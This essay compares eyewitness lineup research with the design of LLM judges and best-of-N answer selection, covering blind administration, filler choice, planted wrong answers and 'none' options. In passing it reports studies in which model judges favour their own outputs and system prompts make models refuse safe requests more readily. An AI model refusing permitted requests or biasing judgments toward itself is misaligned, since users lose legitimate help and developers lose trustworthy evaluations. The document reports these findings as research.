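A second opinion adds little if it rests on the same mistake as the first. *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (Kovera, 2023), written for Robert Williams's lawsuit against the city of Detroit, describes such a case. After a theft from a shop in 2018, police ran a facial recognition search on a still from the surveillance video, and it returned Williams's driver's licence photograph. They then showed a lineup to a security professional who had not witnessed the theft. She compared the six photographs with a still from the same video and picked Williams after seven minutes. The thief wore a hat and his face was badly lit, so the resemblance that misled the software could also have misled her.

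*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in programming. It added one misleading sentence to each task description but left the real goal and the hidden tests unchanged. Suppose the description wrongly implies that an input list is always sorted. The generator may write programs that work only on sorted lists, and a model that writes tests from the same description may never try an unsorted one, so the faulty programs pass.

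For each task, a model wrote 64 programs, and a selector chose among them with the help of tests that a model had also written. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming tasks:

| | Original description | With false premise |
|---|---|---|
| First program is correct | 83.7% | 69.4% |
| At least one of the 64 programs is correct | 90.5% | 84.0% |
| Selected program is correct | 85.8% | 72.0% |
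| A correct program exists but a wrong one is selected | 4.7% | 12.0% |

The false premise lowered final accuracy by 13.8 points. A little under half of that loss came from tasks on which all 64 programs were now wrong. The rest came from the selector, which passed over a correct program more than twice as often. These selection errors increased in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, though the smallest increase was less than half a point.

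Much of the damage comes from the tests. When the prompt included the false premise, the share of tests with inputs that contradicted it fell by 18.9 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model, 12.9 points for the 14-billion model and 9.6 points for the 7-billion model. Selection errors fell for all three models they tried when He and colleagues kept the programs fixed and removed the false sentence only from the test writer's prompt.

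A developer who knew which sentence was false would correct it, so the practical precaution is to avoid passing the generator's assumptions on to the judge. If the generator restates the task or writes a plan, the judge should work from the original request and source documents. If the request itself may be wrong, the check has to come from a source that doesn't depend on it. He et al. found that more programs or tests from the same process recovered little, while checks that did not depend on the premise recovered up to 5.4 points.

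Hiding the whole task from the judge would be a mistake. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model revised its answers on the advice of a judge that could not see the user's instructions. The share of requirements its answers met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas telling the model to revise without advice raised it to 87%. Advice from a judge that saw the general request but not the specific constraints did nearly as much harm.

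### Why the officer should not know the suspect

During the lineup in the Williams case, a detective who knew which photograph showed Williams stayed in the room. An officer in this position can steer a witness without meaning to. Kovera gives the example of a detective who leans forward when the witness seems to be considering the suspect.

Greathouse and Kovera (2009), in *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge*, tested 234 pairs of participants, each a witness and a lineup administrator. Only some of the administrators knew who the suspect was. This knowledge mattered most when witnesses saw all the photographs together and had not been told that the culprit might be absent. Under those conditions, witnesses with an informed administrator picked the suspect more often and fillers less often, but the rate at which they rejected the lineup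 did not change significantly.

This shift is harmful because it turns errors that the police would recognize into evidence against the suspect. Overall, the diagnosticity of a suspect identification was twice as high with blind administrators. More cautious witnesses could also raise diagnosticity, but that is unlikely here because the rejection rate stayed steady. The participants could not have detected the problem themselves, since informed administrators showed more biasing behaviour but neither they nor their witnesses reported more pressure than the other pairs did.

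Later studies support blind administration but differ on when it matters most. In *Blind Sequential Lineup Administration Reduces Both False Identifications and Confidence*, Charman and Quiroz (2016) assigned 312 students to act as administrators or witnesses. Even with neutral instructions and photographs shown one at a time, administrators who knew which photograph showed the suspect increased false identifications but not correct ones. They also made witnesses more confident in their false identifications. Hidden cameras showed that these informed administrators were more likely to smile while the witness looked at the suspect's photograph. Kovera and Evelo call blind administration the least studied of the lineup reforms and acknowledge that the size of its effect varies considerably.

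An administrator's knowledge can also affect the written record. Berry and Rodriguez studied this in *Administrator blindness affects the recording of eyewitness lineup outcomes* (2019), and Kovera and Evelo's review concludes that officers can report the same witness response differently depending on what they know. Blindness doesn't remove every influence. In *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses’ Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021), an administrator's reactions affected witnesses who knew that the administrator did not know who the suspect was. New Jersey's jury instructions describe a simple substitute for when no uninformed officer is available, in which the officer does not see the photographs while the witness looks at them.

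### What to hide from a model judge

The cues that reach a model judge are in its prompt, so they are easier to find than a lineup administrator's smile. A developer can save every prompt and check what the judge saw. The 2020 recommendations include a similar step for police, which is to record the whole lineup procedure on video. The details to look for in the prompts are the name of the model that wrote each answer, the votes of other judges, the number of times each answer occurred, and any sign of which result the developer wants.

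Names are the easiest cue to remove, and they can bias a judge on their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models make selections instead of writing text, so that no judge could recognize its own style. Without labels, the judges showed no preference for their own selections. With labels, they scored selections marked as their own higher and those marked as another's lower, whether or not the labels were true.

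An answer's wording may reveal which model wrote it, even when the name is removed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Each judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight, and explicitly knowing who wrote the answer did not explain the difference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own outputs when they used rubrics, and that the bias was stronger for outputs a judge recognized as its own. Using a judge from another developer avoids the most direct form of the problem, but using a different model from the same developer may not, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured their own model family.

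Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error, because a model that gets a question wrong often fails to detect the error in its answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often it prefers an equally poor answer from a model of similar ability. If the figures were 30% and 28%, only two percentage points would count as self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed almost no bias. Because even the direction of the bias varies between judges, a developer has to measure it for the particular judge being used.

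In best-of-N selection, one model usually writes all the candidates, so a judge's preference for that model gives no candidate an advantage over the others. The preference could still raise all their scores. The judge would then rank the candidates as before but be more likely to accept the best candidate even when all of them are bad.

Popularity is harder to deal with, because a common answer is often right. In their experiment with medical questions, Ji and colleagues also compared two ways for models to review one another's initial answers. In an open committee, every contribution was labeled with its source. On an anonymous evidence board, the models pooled their arguments without attribution. In contested cases, where the most common initial answer was wrong but a less common one was right, the popular wrong answer won 73% of the time in the committee and 60% on the board.

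This is only weak evidence that anonymity protects minority answers, because the two methods also differed in how they presented the arguments and how much text the models processed. The committee used about 11 times as many tokens as a single answer, and the board used about six times as many. The board was also no more accurate overall, at 41.9% compared with 42.2% for the committee. Losses elsewhere must have offset its gains in the contested cases, perhaps because it abandoned some popular answers that were right. A cleaner test would give one judge the same arguments in the same format and change only the labels.

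A developer can still use the candidates' popularity without showing it to the judge. The judge can rank the candidates first, and the program can then combine that ranking with the vote, as the best selection rules in Ji and colleagues' study did. The same arrangement works for several judges if each gives its verdict before seeing the others'.

No one seems to have directly tested what happens when a model judge knows which outcome the developer prefers, but the lineup research gives some reason for concern. Kovera cites a 2012 experiment in which some witnesses heard a suggestion that the culprit was in the lineup before they received the standard warning that he might not be. The suggestion made the warning less effective and left witnesses more confident, including those who chose wrongly. A developer who writes "confirm that this fix solves the problem" and later adds that the fix may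 be wrong could be making the same mistake.

A developer can test whether a suspected cue affects the judge by running it twice on the same candidates, once with the cue and once without. The developer should compare both which candidate wins and how often the judge rejects the whole set. In Greathouse and Kovera's experiment, the rejection rate alone would not have shown that the administrators were influencing the choice.

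## Composing the set of candidates

Even if the officer gives no hints, the lineup itself can reveal who the suspect is. Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016), in *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects*, recount the case of Leonard Callace. In 1986 a woman described her attacker as a white man with reddish-blonde, afro-style hair and a full beard. Callace had a full beard but straight hair. The five other men in his lineup had only moustaches, so he would have stood out whether he was guilty or innocent. She picked him, and he served six years in prison before DNA evidence showed that he was not the attacker.

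Fillers draw wrong picks away from an innocent suspect only if a witness could plausibly choose them. Fillers who share the suspect's most noticeable feature also force the witness to rely on something else.

### What happens when the suspect stands out

Colloff and colleagues tested this on 8,925 people, who watched one of four short videos of a staged crime. Each culprit had a distinctive mark on his face. In the unfair lineups, only the suspect had such a mark. For the fair lineups, the researchers added a similar mark to every face, pixelated that part of every face, or covered it with a black rectangle. The three fair methods gave much the same results, so the table shows only the first:

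| Response | Only the suspect has the mark | Everyone has a similar mark |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit present: picks the culprit | 56.7% | 30.8% |
| Culprit present: picks a filler | 18.6% | 34.0% |
| Culprit present: picks nobody | 24.8% | 35.2% |
| Culprit absent: picks the innocent suspect | 35.8% | 9.2% |
| Culprit absent: picks a filler | 21.5% | 45.8% |
| Culprit absent: picks nobody | 42.7% | 45.0% |

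The 9.2% is an estimate, one sixth of all wrong picks, because the fair lineups without the culprit had no designated suspect. Witnesses rejected fair and unfair culprit-absent lineups about equally often, but the unfair lineups shifted most of the wrong picks onto the innocent suspect.

The unfair lineup also produced many more correct identifications, but not enough to offset the false ones. If half of all suspects were guilty, 77% of the suspects identified from fair lineups would be guilty, compared with 61% from unfair ones. Witnesses who saw unfair lineups were also less accurate at every level of confidence, including the highest. Colloff and colleagues suggest that these witnesses gave weight to the mark, which could not distinguish the culprit from an innocent man with a similar one.

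A candidate answer can also stand out for reasons unrelated to its correctness, such as being the only one with headings or the only one that runs to three pages. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports that some LLM judges disliked very long answers while others preferred them. As a remedy similar to those used for lineups, the developer can strip the formatting from every answer with a program or write a prompt that requires the same layout for all of them.

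### How similar the fillers should be

Police usually choose fillers who look like the suspect. Researchers more often choose people who fit the witness's description of the culprit. If the witness described a clean-shaven white man in his twenties, every filler must be one too, but the fillers may differ from the suspect in any other way. Shen, Colloff and colleagues (2022) note in *Modeling face similarity in police lineups* that quite a few police departments look for the closest resemblance they can find. At the extreme, this policy would produce a lineup of near-twins, and even a witness with a good memory would be unable to pick out the culprit.

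Experiments support choosing fillers who match the description. *Lineup fairness* compared the two methods and found that witnesses told guilty from innocent suspects as well, and sometimes better, when the fillers matched the description. In a 2021 experiment with about 10,000 people, which Shen and colleagues reanalyze, all the fillers fitted the description, but some looked much more like the suspect than others. Witnesses picked the culprit most often when the fillers resembled him least, while the rate of false identifications did not measurably change. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend that police first gather people who fit the description and then choose those who otherwise look least like the suspect.

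Fitzgerald, Price and colleagues, in *The effect of suspect-filler similarity on eyewitness identification decisions*, pooled earlier experiments and found that witnesses identified the suspect, whether guilty or innocent, far more often when the fillers looked little like the suspect. Such fillers are safe only if they still fit what the witness remembers and reported.

A model by Shen and colleagues helps explain why extra resemblance does harm. In the model, each face has 20 features with five possible settings, and the witness has described five of the culprit's features to the police. A filler who fits the description matches the witness's memory on those five and, by chance, on about three of the other 15, for a total of about eight. Suppose the police also require each filler to share five undescribed features with the suspect. If the suspect is the culprit, the fillers now match the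 memory on about 12 features, so the culprit is harder to pick out. If the suspect is innocent, the culprit lacks most of those extra features, so the fillers still match the memory on only about eight and the suspect gains little protection.

The advice about fillers may not apply when an innocent suspect looks strikingly like the culprit, because the innocent suspect in the 2021 experiment resembled the culprit only moderately. Shen and colleagues also conclude that witnesses judge how far a face stands out from the rest of the lineup, but when Meyer-Grant and Klauer tested that rule, other data contradicted it. The advice rests on what witnesses did, so it doesn't depend on who is right about the rule.

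### The dud effect

Four experiments with students suggest that including fillers who look nothing like the culprit can be harmful. In the first, 110 students watched a video of a man planting a bomb and then had to choose someone from a lineup that did not include him. Half the lineups contained two innocent men who looked somewhat like the bomber. The others contained the same two men and four "duds" who looked nothing like him. Only two students picked a dud, but the students who saw the duds were more confident in their wrong choices, with an average rating of 7.9 out of 10 compared with 6.6.

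In the second experiment, students could answer "not there". The duds raised the share who wrongly picked one of the two lookalikes from 32% to 50%. This increase did not appear in the last two experiments, but those tests included far fewer people (73 and 26, compared with 203). The effect on confidence appeared in all four experiments. In the fourth, which varied how much the extra men resembled the culprit, only the least similar men produced this effect.

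The likely cause is that both lookalikes, including the one the student had not picked, seemed more like the culprit by contrast with men who looked nothing like him. The effect matters because police and juries treat a confident witness as a reliable one. It also cannot be detected by a common test of lineup fairness, in which people who never saw the crime try to find the suspect from the description alone. Nobody picks the duds in this test, so the result is the same with or without them.

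A reward model that scores each answer separately cannot show this effect, but a judge that reads all the answers together might. Best-of-N sets often contain obvious failures, such as an answer that stops mid-sentence or addresses a different question. A developer could repeat the experiment by giving the judge two plausible wrong answers, with and without four hopeless ones, and comparing its confidence and rejection rate between the two conditions. If the hopeless answers raise its confidence, a program should remove them before the judge reads the set.

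Related research shows that an irrelevant option can change a language model's choice. A decoy is an option that is worse in every respect than one of two alternatives, but not the other. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted a classic consumer experiment on decoys for language models. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that adding a decoy candidate moved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 towards the applicant who was better than the decoy in every respect. These are old models, and hiring involves a trade-off between qualities that has no single right answer. The effect may be weaker when the judge can check the answers, as with a calculation.

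### Planting answers known to be wrong

A developer could plant wrong answers among the candidates and take a judge's choice of one as a sign that the judge may be unreliable, much as police can when a witness picks a filler. A limited search for work on decoys and LLM judges found no study that tried this.

The developer must be certain that the planted answers are wrong, even when nobody knows the right answer. For a programming task, the developer can plant a program that fails a test the judge cannot see. For a mathematical proof, the developer can take a spare attempt and change one step to something false, such as 7 × 8 = 54. For a question about a document, the planted answer can state a figure that the document contradicts. An edit can accidentally repair an earlier mistake, so the developer should check that the finished answer is wrong.

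Research on fillers suggests that these answers should meet the explicit requirements of the question, as good fillers fit the witness's description, but should not be lightly edited copies of another answer in the set. They should also come from the same generator and have the same format as the other answers, so that nothing gives them away. Colloff and colleagues tested for this by asking 39 people which face in a lineup had not been digitally altered, and they guessed no better than chance. A developer could run a similar test by showing a separate model the answers without the question and asking which ones are planted. The order of the answers should also be random, because *Justice or Prejudice?* found that judges became more sensitive to position as the number of answers grew.

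Difficulty also matters, because a planted wrong answer that no judge would ever pick cannot reveal an unreliable judge. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found a similar problem when judges ranked models by comparing each with a single reference model, or "anchor". The strongest anchor, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts could not show which of the others was better. Anchors of middling quality produced more accurate rankings. The study supports choosing wrong answers that judges sometimes pick, although it did not involve planted errors.

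Suppose the developer adds two planted wrong answers to each set of six, and the judge picks a planted one in 5% of sets. If the judge is equally likely to pick any wrong answer, it picks an ordinary wrong answer in 15% of sets when all six are wrong, and in fewer when some are right. This would give the developer a running estimate of the judge's errors without any labels. But if the judge is only half as likely to pick a planted answer as an ordinary wrong one, the true figure could be as high as 30%. The developer should therefore first compare how often the judge picks each kind of wrong answer on sets with known labels.

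If the judge picks a planted answer, that is clear evidence that its choice in that set is unreliable. The program should not just delete that answer and ask again. In the 1993 removal experiment, most of the people who would have picked the culprit apparently picked someone else when he was missing, and a judge might likewise switch to another answer.

Avoiding the planted answers proves much less. A judge choosing at random among six ordinary answers and two planted ones would avoid the planted ones three times out of four, even if all six ordinary answers were wrong. A judge might also spot artificial errors easily but miss the errors the generator makes naturally.

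Planting answers also has a drawback, because it gives the judge more wrong answers to accept and may change how it rates the others. Before using the method, a developer should run the same labelled sets with and without the planted answers and check that the judge still finds the right answers as often.

### How set size affects false acceptances

Suppose a judge accepts each wrong answer with probability f, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one of N wrong answers is

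1 − (1 − f)^N.

If a judge has a 5% chance of accepting any wrong answer, independently of the others, its risk of accepting at least one is 5% for a single wrong answer, 34% for a set of eight and 81% for a set of 32. To keep the risk at 5% for a set of 32, the judge could accept only about one wrong answer in 600.

Shared mistakes make real errors less independent than this, and the table shows how much that matters. In every row, the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers on average:

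| How the errors are spread across questions | 1 wrong answer | 8 wrong answers | 32 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% accepted on every question, independently | 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 41% accepted on one question in ten, 1% on the rest | 5% | 17% | 35% |
| 50% accepted on one question in ten, none on the rest | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Answers to a question accepted or rejected all together | 5% | 5% | 5% |

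Clustered errors make all-wrong sets less dangerous on average than the formula implies, but on questions where the judge is vulnerable, it will accept several wrong answers that seem to confirm one another. Test sets should therefore be as large as the sets the system will use.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested eight real LLM judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers, ten times the rate in the table, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. This result is about several judges reading one answer, so it does not show whether the wrong answers in one set tend to be accepted together. But Iyengar also found that the judges' error rates on a set of graduate-level science questions varied with the difficulty of the question, which is the kind of clustering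 in the middle rows of the table.

Larger sets are also more likely to contain a right answer, so a developer has to weigh the two effects. Iyengar derives a formula for a program that returns one of the accepted answers at random:

P(returns a right answer) = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Here a is the chance that a new attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. Take a hard question that the generator gets right 2% of the time, and a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.018 and s is 0.067, which gives these results:

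| Number of candidates | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| 8 | 11% | 31% | 57% |
| 32 | 24% | 65% | 11% |

At every size, only 27% of the returned answers are right, because the ratio a / s does not depend on N. Generating more candidates makes the program return an answer more often but does not make those answers more reliable. On a question that the generator gets right 20% of the time, 82% of the answers the same judge accepts would be right. Extra candidates therefore help much more on moderately difficult questions than on very hard ones, where all-wrong sets are most common.

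Larger lineups also lead to more wrong picks, but many of these fall on fillers. In *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions*, witnesses saw lineups of three or six people, shown together. When the culprit was absent, the share of witnesses who picked somebody was about 42% with three people and 44% with six. If each face had attracted wrong picks independently, doubling the number of faces would have raised that share to about 67%. Picks of the innocent suspect fell from 18% to 11%, because the wrong picks were spread over more fillers. However, correct identifications of the culprit also fell, from 49% to 37%. *A meta-analysis of lineup size effects on eyewitness identification* found the same trade-off across 14 experiments with 17,088 participants.

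Other lineups show a steeper rise in wrong picks as people are added. Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025), in *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, found that witnesses correctly rejected 71% of six-person lineups and 61% of nine-person ones, which is close to what would happen if errors on each lineup member were independent. But the estimated risk to an innocent suspect did not rise. It was 4.9% with six people, 4.3% with nine and 3.4% with twelve, and the differences were not statistically significant.

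A developer cannot divide the error rate by the size of the set in this way, because every wrong pick counts as an error. A larger lineup protects an innocent suspect, but a larger set of candidate answers only gives a model judge more wrong answers to choose from, unless one of the added answers is right.

### When a large search finds a lookalike

Adding candidates also makes the best wrong candidate stronger. For example, facial recognition software that searches a collection of photographs for a culprit who isn't in it will still return the closest match, and the larger the collection, the closer that match is likely to be. If the police then put this person in a lineup, the suspect is an innocent person the software selected for looking like the culprit.

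Besides their search of 500 booking photographs, Argueta and colleagues searched collections of 5,000 and about 24,000. They showed students the closest innocent match from each search alongside the same five fillers:

| Photographs searched | Picks the innocent lookalike | Picks a filler | Picks nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

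The software's similarity score between the culprit and the lookalike rose from 0.18 to 0.41, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The lookalikes from the largest collection resembled the fillers about as much as the others did, so a worse choice of fillers is unlikely to explain the result. The evidence is still limited, because the 20.2% represents 21 picks in 104 lineups and all eight culprits were Black men. The paper's further conclusion, that larger searches make witnesses more confident in their errors, has weaker support. Confidence was higher for the largest collection than for the middle one, but not significantly higher than for the smallest.

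Real searches are far larger. The one that led to Robert Williams's arrest covered about 49 million photographs. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026, quoted by Argueta and colleagues, forbids police from holding a lineup for a suspect found through facial recognition unless other evidence points to that person. Better fillers could not replace this rule, because the suspect really does resemble the culprit, but that resemblance is poor evidence of guilt when software has searched thousands of faces to find it.

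Best-of-N selection has a similar effect on wrong answers. For a judge with a d' of 1.3, a typical wrong answer gives evidence of 0 and a typical right answer 1.3. If the wrong answers are independent, the strongest of eight averages about 1.4 and the strongest of 32 about 2.1. The best of eight wrong answers therefore scores slightly higher than a typical right answer, partly because it was selected from so many. Asking the same judge to confirm the winner adds little. A useful check needs evidence that was not used in the selection, such as a test that has not yet been run on the program.

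Stronger generators can also produce more convincing wrong answers, even without a larger set. Among 17 models that Iyengar compared on the HumanEval programming tasks, the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a larger version of Llama 3.1 passed a fixed threshold more often than those from a smaller one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. A developer who upgrades the generator but keeps the same judge and threshold may therefore accept more wrong answers.

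## Letting the judge reject every candidate

A carefully composed set of answers does not help a judge that has to pick one. Police address the equivalent problem with witnesses by telling them, before they look at the lineup, that the culprit may or may not be in it and that they need not choose anyone. Psychologists call these instructions unbiased. Biased instructions state or imply that the culprit is there and that the witness's job is to find him. A developer can give an LLM judge a similar warning, or train a reward model on choices in which people could reject every answer.

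### What the warning does to witnesses

In 1981, Malpass and Devine staged an act of vandalism and later showed live lineups to 100 witnesses. They led some witnesses to believe that the vandal was in the lineup and gave them a response form without a "none of the above" option. They told the others that he might be absent and gave them a form with that option. Wells and colleagues report that when the vandal was absent, 78% of the first group picked someone, compared with 33% of the second. When he was present, 87% of the second group identified him and the rest rejected the lineup, while all the first group's errors were picks of the wrong person.

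The experiment combined the warning with the "none" option, so it cannot show which mattered more. A witness may pick someone just to complete a form that has no place for a rejection.

The psychologist Nancy Steblay pooled later experiments. In her 1997 review, the warning reduced picks when the culprit was absent and had no effect on correct identifications when he was present. Her 2013 update appears in *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, a set of slides on the National Academies' website, and covers 16 experiments with 3,200 witnesses. The last row below follows from the two above it:

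| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit absent: picks anyone | 70% | 43% |
| Culprit absent: picks the designated innocent suspect | 40% | 19% |
| Culprit present: picks the culprit | 59% | 54% |
| Culprit present: picks a filler | 26% | 15% |
| Culprit present: picks nobody | 15% | 31% |

When the culprit was present, the warning raised the share of witnesses who picked nobody by 16 points. Picks of fillers fell by 11 points and picks of the culprit by five, so most of the picks it prevented would have been wrong even in these lineups.

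In *Blackstone and the Balance of Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, Clark averaged 19 comparisons and found a more even tradeoff between reducing false identifications and losing correct ones. The warning lowered false identifications from 15.1% to 8.9% and correct ones from 59.6% to 53.2%. Clark considers the recommendation to warn witnesses uncontroversial, but describes the warning's effect as very small and rejects the claim that it has no downside.

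Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how often the suspect is guilty. By these averages, it loses about six correct identifications per 100 guilty suspects and prevents about six false ones per 100 innocent suspects. If lineups contained ten guilty suspects for every innocent one, as in Clark's illustration, the police would lose about ten correct identifications for each false one they avoided. The jurist William Blackstone endorsed the same ratio when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

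None of these averages is very secure. In *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), the National Research Council examined the quantitative reviews of eyewitness research, including Steblay's and Clark's, and found that none met all current standards for such reviews and few met even a majority. Witnesses also still make many errors after hearing the warning. Every witness in the 1993 removal experiment had heard it, and 68% still picked someone when the researchers removed the culprit from the lineup.

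### Why this looks like a change of criterion

The warning gives the witness no new information about the culprit's face. It can only change how the witness uses what they remember, most obviously by making them demand a closer match. If that is its only effect, correct and false identifications should both fall while d' stays about the same.

Clark's averages fit this account. With the warning, d' rises from about 1.3 to 1.4 and the criterion, c, rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Since d' tends to increase with strictness, its small rise may not be a gain in skill. Clark et al. (2015) agree, placing both kinds of instruction on one ROC curve at different criteria.

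Steblay's figures fit less well. Her rates for the culprit and the innocent suspect imply that d' rose from about 0.5 to 1.0 as c rose from 0 to 0.4. This comparison is rough because not every experiment designates an innocent suspect, so the two rates may not come from the same experiments. Skill may have improved somewhat, but caution clearly increased in both sets of figures.

Wells and colleagues took the 87% in the vandalism experiment as evidence that the warning does more than make witnesses reluctant to choose. A change of criterion alone could have produced the same result if the witnesses remembered the vandal well and the unwarned ones had been accepting almost any resemblance. Suppose a judge of single answers has a d' of 2.5 and accepts 55% of wrong answers. If it raises its threshold until it accepts only 15% of wrong answers, it still accepts 93% of right answers, down from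 99.6%. An experiment with 100 witnesses spread over four conditions would be too small to detect that drop.

A developer who adds a "none" option should therefore expect to lose some correct choices. The loss will be small if the judge is skilled and was previously far too lenient, and large if it can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Four ways to word the choice

When an LLM judge compares two answers, the prompt can force it to choose one, allow it to declare a tie, or let it respond that neither is acceptable. The developer can also ask first whether any answer is correct, and request a choice only if the judge says yes. The table shows how a perfect judge would respond under each wording:

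| Wording | One right, one wrong | Both right, equally good | Both wrong, equally bad | Both wrong, one better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks the right one | Picks either | Picks either | Picks the better one |
| Tie allowed | Picks the right one | Tie | Tie | Picks the better one |
| "Neither is acceptable" allowed | Picks the right one | Picks either | Neither | Neither |
| First question: is any correct? | Yes, then the right one | Yes, then either | No | No |

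A tie means that the two answers are about equally good, so both could be right or both wrong. A program that treated ties as rejections would throw away pairs of right answers. It would also accept a wrong answer whenever the other was worse, because even a perfect judge would pick the better of the two.

The option "neither is acceptable" measures the answers' quality only if the prompt defines "acceptable". Otherwise, one judge may reject an answer for a spelling mistake while another accepts anything relevant. "Neither is correct" is less ambiguous for questions with a single correct answer.

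Rejecting both answers also differs from being unable to judge them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) let judges answer "cannot assess" when they checked texts against individual criteria, and left these responses out of the accuracy figures. This is reasonable because an abstention is neither right nor wrong. But "neither is correct" is a verdict, and a developer has to count it as an error when a right answer was present.

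The separate first question corresponds to detection, and the choice that follows corresponds to identification. The main advantage of asking the first question separately is that the judge decides whether a right answer exists before it has picked a candidate, which could bias that decision. But if the judge wrongly says yes, a forced choice in the second step guarantees a false acceptance. The second prompt should therefore also allow "none", and it should not say that one of the answers is correct, because that would act as a biased instruction.

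A developer can separate the two changes that Malpass and Devine made together by testing four prompts: one with only the warning that every answer may be wrong, one with only the "none" option, one with both, and one with neither. The developer can run each prompt on matched sets of answers with and without the right one. No published study seems to have compared all four prompts on the same answers.

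### What an extra option does to coverage

One informal test shows how much a permissive option can cost. On the blog softwaredoug, Doug Turnbull, who teaches a course on AI-powered search, describes asking a language model which of two furniture products better matched a search query. The test used 1,000 pairs and compared the model's choices with the relevance ratings that people had given the products. In one version the model had to choose. In another it could answer "neither", and the prompt told it to prefer a product only on compelling evidence. Turnbull also tried asking about each pair twice, with the products in opposite orders, and kept only the choices that agreed. The numbers of agreeing and disagreeing choices follow from the percentages he reports:

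| Method | Pairs decided | Choices agreeing with people | Choices disagreeing | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 1,000 | 751 | 249 | 75% |
| "Neither" allowed | 171 | 146 | 25 | 85% |
| Forced choice in both orders | 658 | 579 | 79 | 88% |
| "Neither" allowed, in both orders | 119 | 108 | 11 | 91% |

Allowing the judge to answer "neither" removed most of the errors, but the number of good choices fell by 605. The model used the option selectively, since dropping pairs at random would have left agreement at 75%. Even so, forcing a choice and checking that it stayed the same in both orders gave higher agreement and decided almost four times as many pairs. This check can fail when every answer is bad, because a judge can prefer the same bad answer in both orders.

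The test also shows how ambiguous "neither" can be. In Turnbull's example, the query was "leather chairs" and the products were a salon task chair and a chair upholstered in cotton. The model answered "Neither - not confident". It may have meant that neither chair was suitable, or that it could not tell which was more suitable. The prompt encouraged the second reading by defining "neither" as a need for more information. The results are therefore evidence about abstention, not about recognizing that both options are bad. A developer could use the same data to test for that recognition, because people had rated each product separately from 0 to 2. The developer would select the pairs in which both products received a 0 and count how often the model rejected both.

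### Prompts moved the criterion more than the skill

If a "none" option acts on models as the warning acts on witnesses, changing the prompt should change how readily a judge rejects answers more than how well it tells them apart. The closest evidence, from November 2026, concerns a different decision, whether to refuse a user's request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied this decision in 13 models. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt (the developer's standing instruction to a model), some stressing refusal and others direct answers or clarifying questions, with one vague and two more explicit versions of each. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

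The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c and 8% of the variation in d', after controlling for the model and the prompt's clarity. Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. More explicit wording also led to more refusals. The most explicit prompts told the model what to do when unsure, for example to refuse by default. Compared with vague prompts, they lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 (a lower c here means more refusals), while d' hardly changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. At those averages, a model would refuse about 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and about 6% of safe ones instead of 5%.

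The choice of model affected d' far more than any prompt did. If judging answers works the same way, a developer who needs a more discerning judge should look for another model, or give the judge better evidence, before spending much time on the wording of the "none" option. But judging answers may work differently. Deciding whether a request is harmful is a different task from finding an error in a proof, and a prompt that makes a judge work through the problem may well improve its skill. The study also tested its three strongest models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

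### A reward model with a fixed score for "none"

A reward model outputs only a number, so *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) builds the option to reject into the model's training data. Labelers see one or more answers and may choose the best one or reject them all. Economists who study consumer choice call rejecting everything the "outside option", as when a shopper leaves without buying anything.

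The mathematics extends the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a true value, and so does the outside option, whose value is the standard that an answer to this particular question has to meet. The labeller perceives each value with some random noise and chooses whatever seems highest. Rho and Lee then subtract the outside option's value from all the others, so that "none" always scores 0. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the probability of choosing answer i from a set of N is

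P(i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_N))

and the probability of rejecting them all is

P(none) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_N)).

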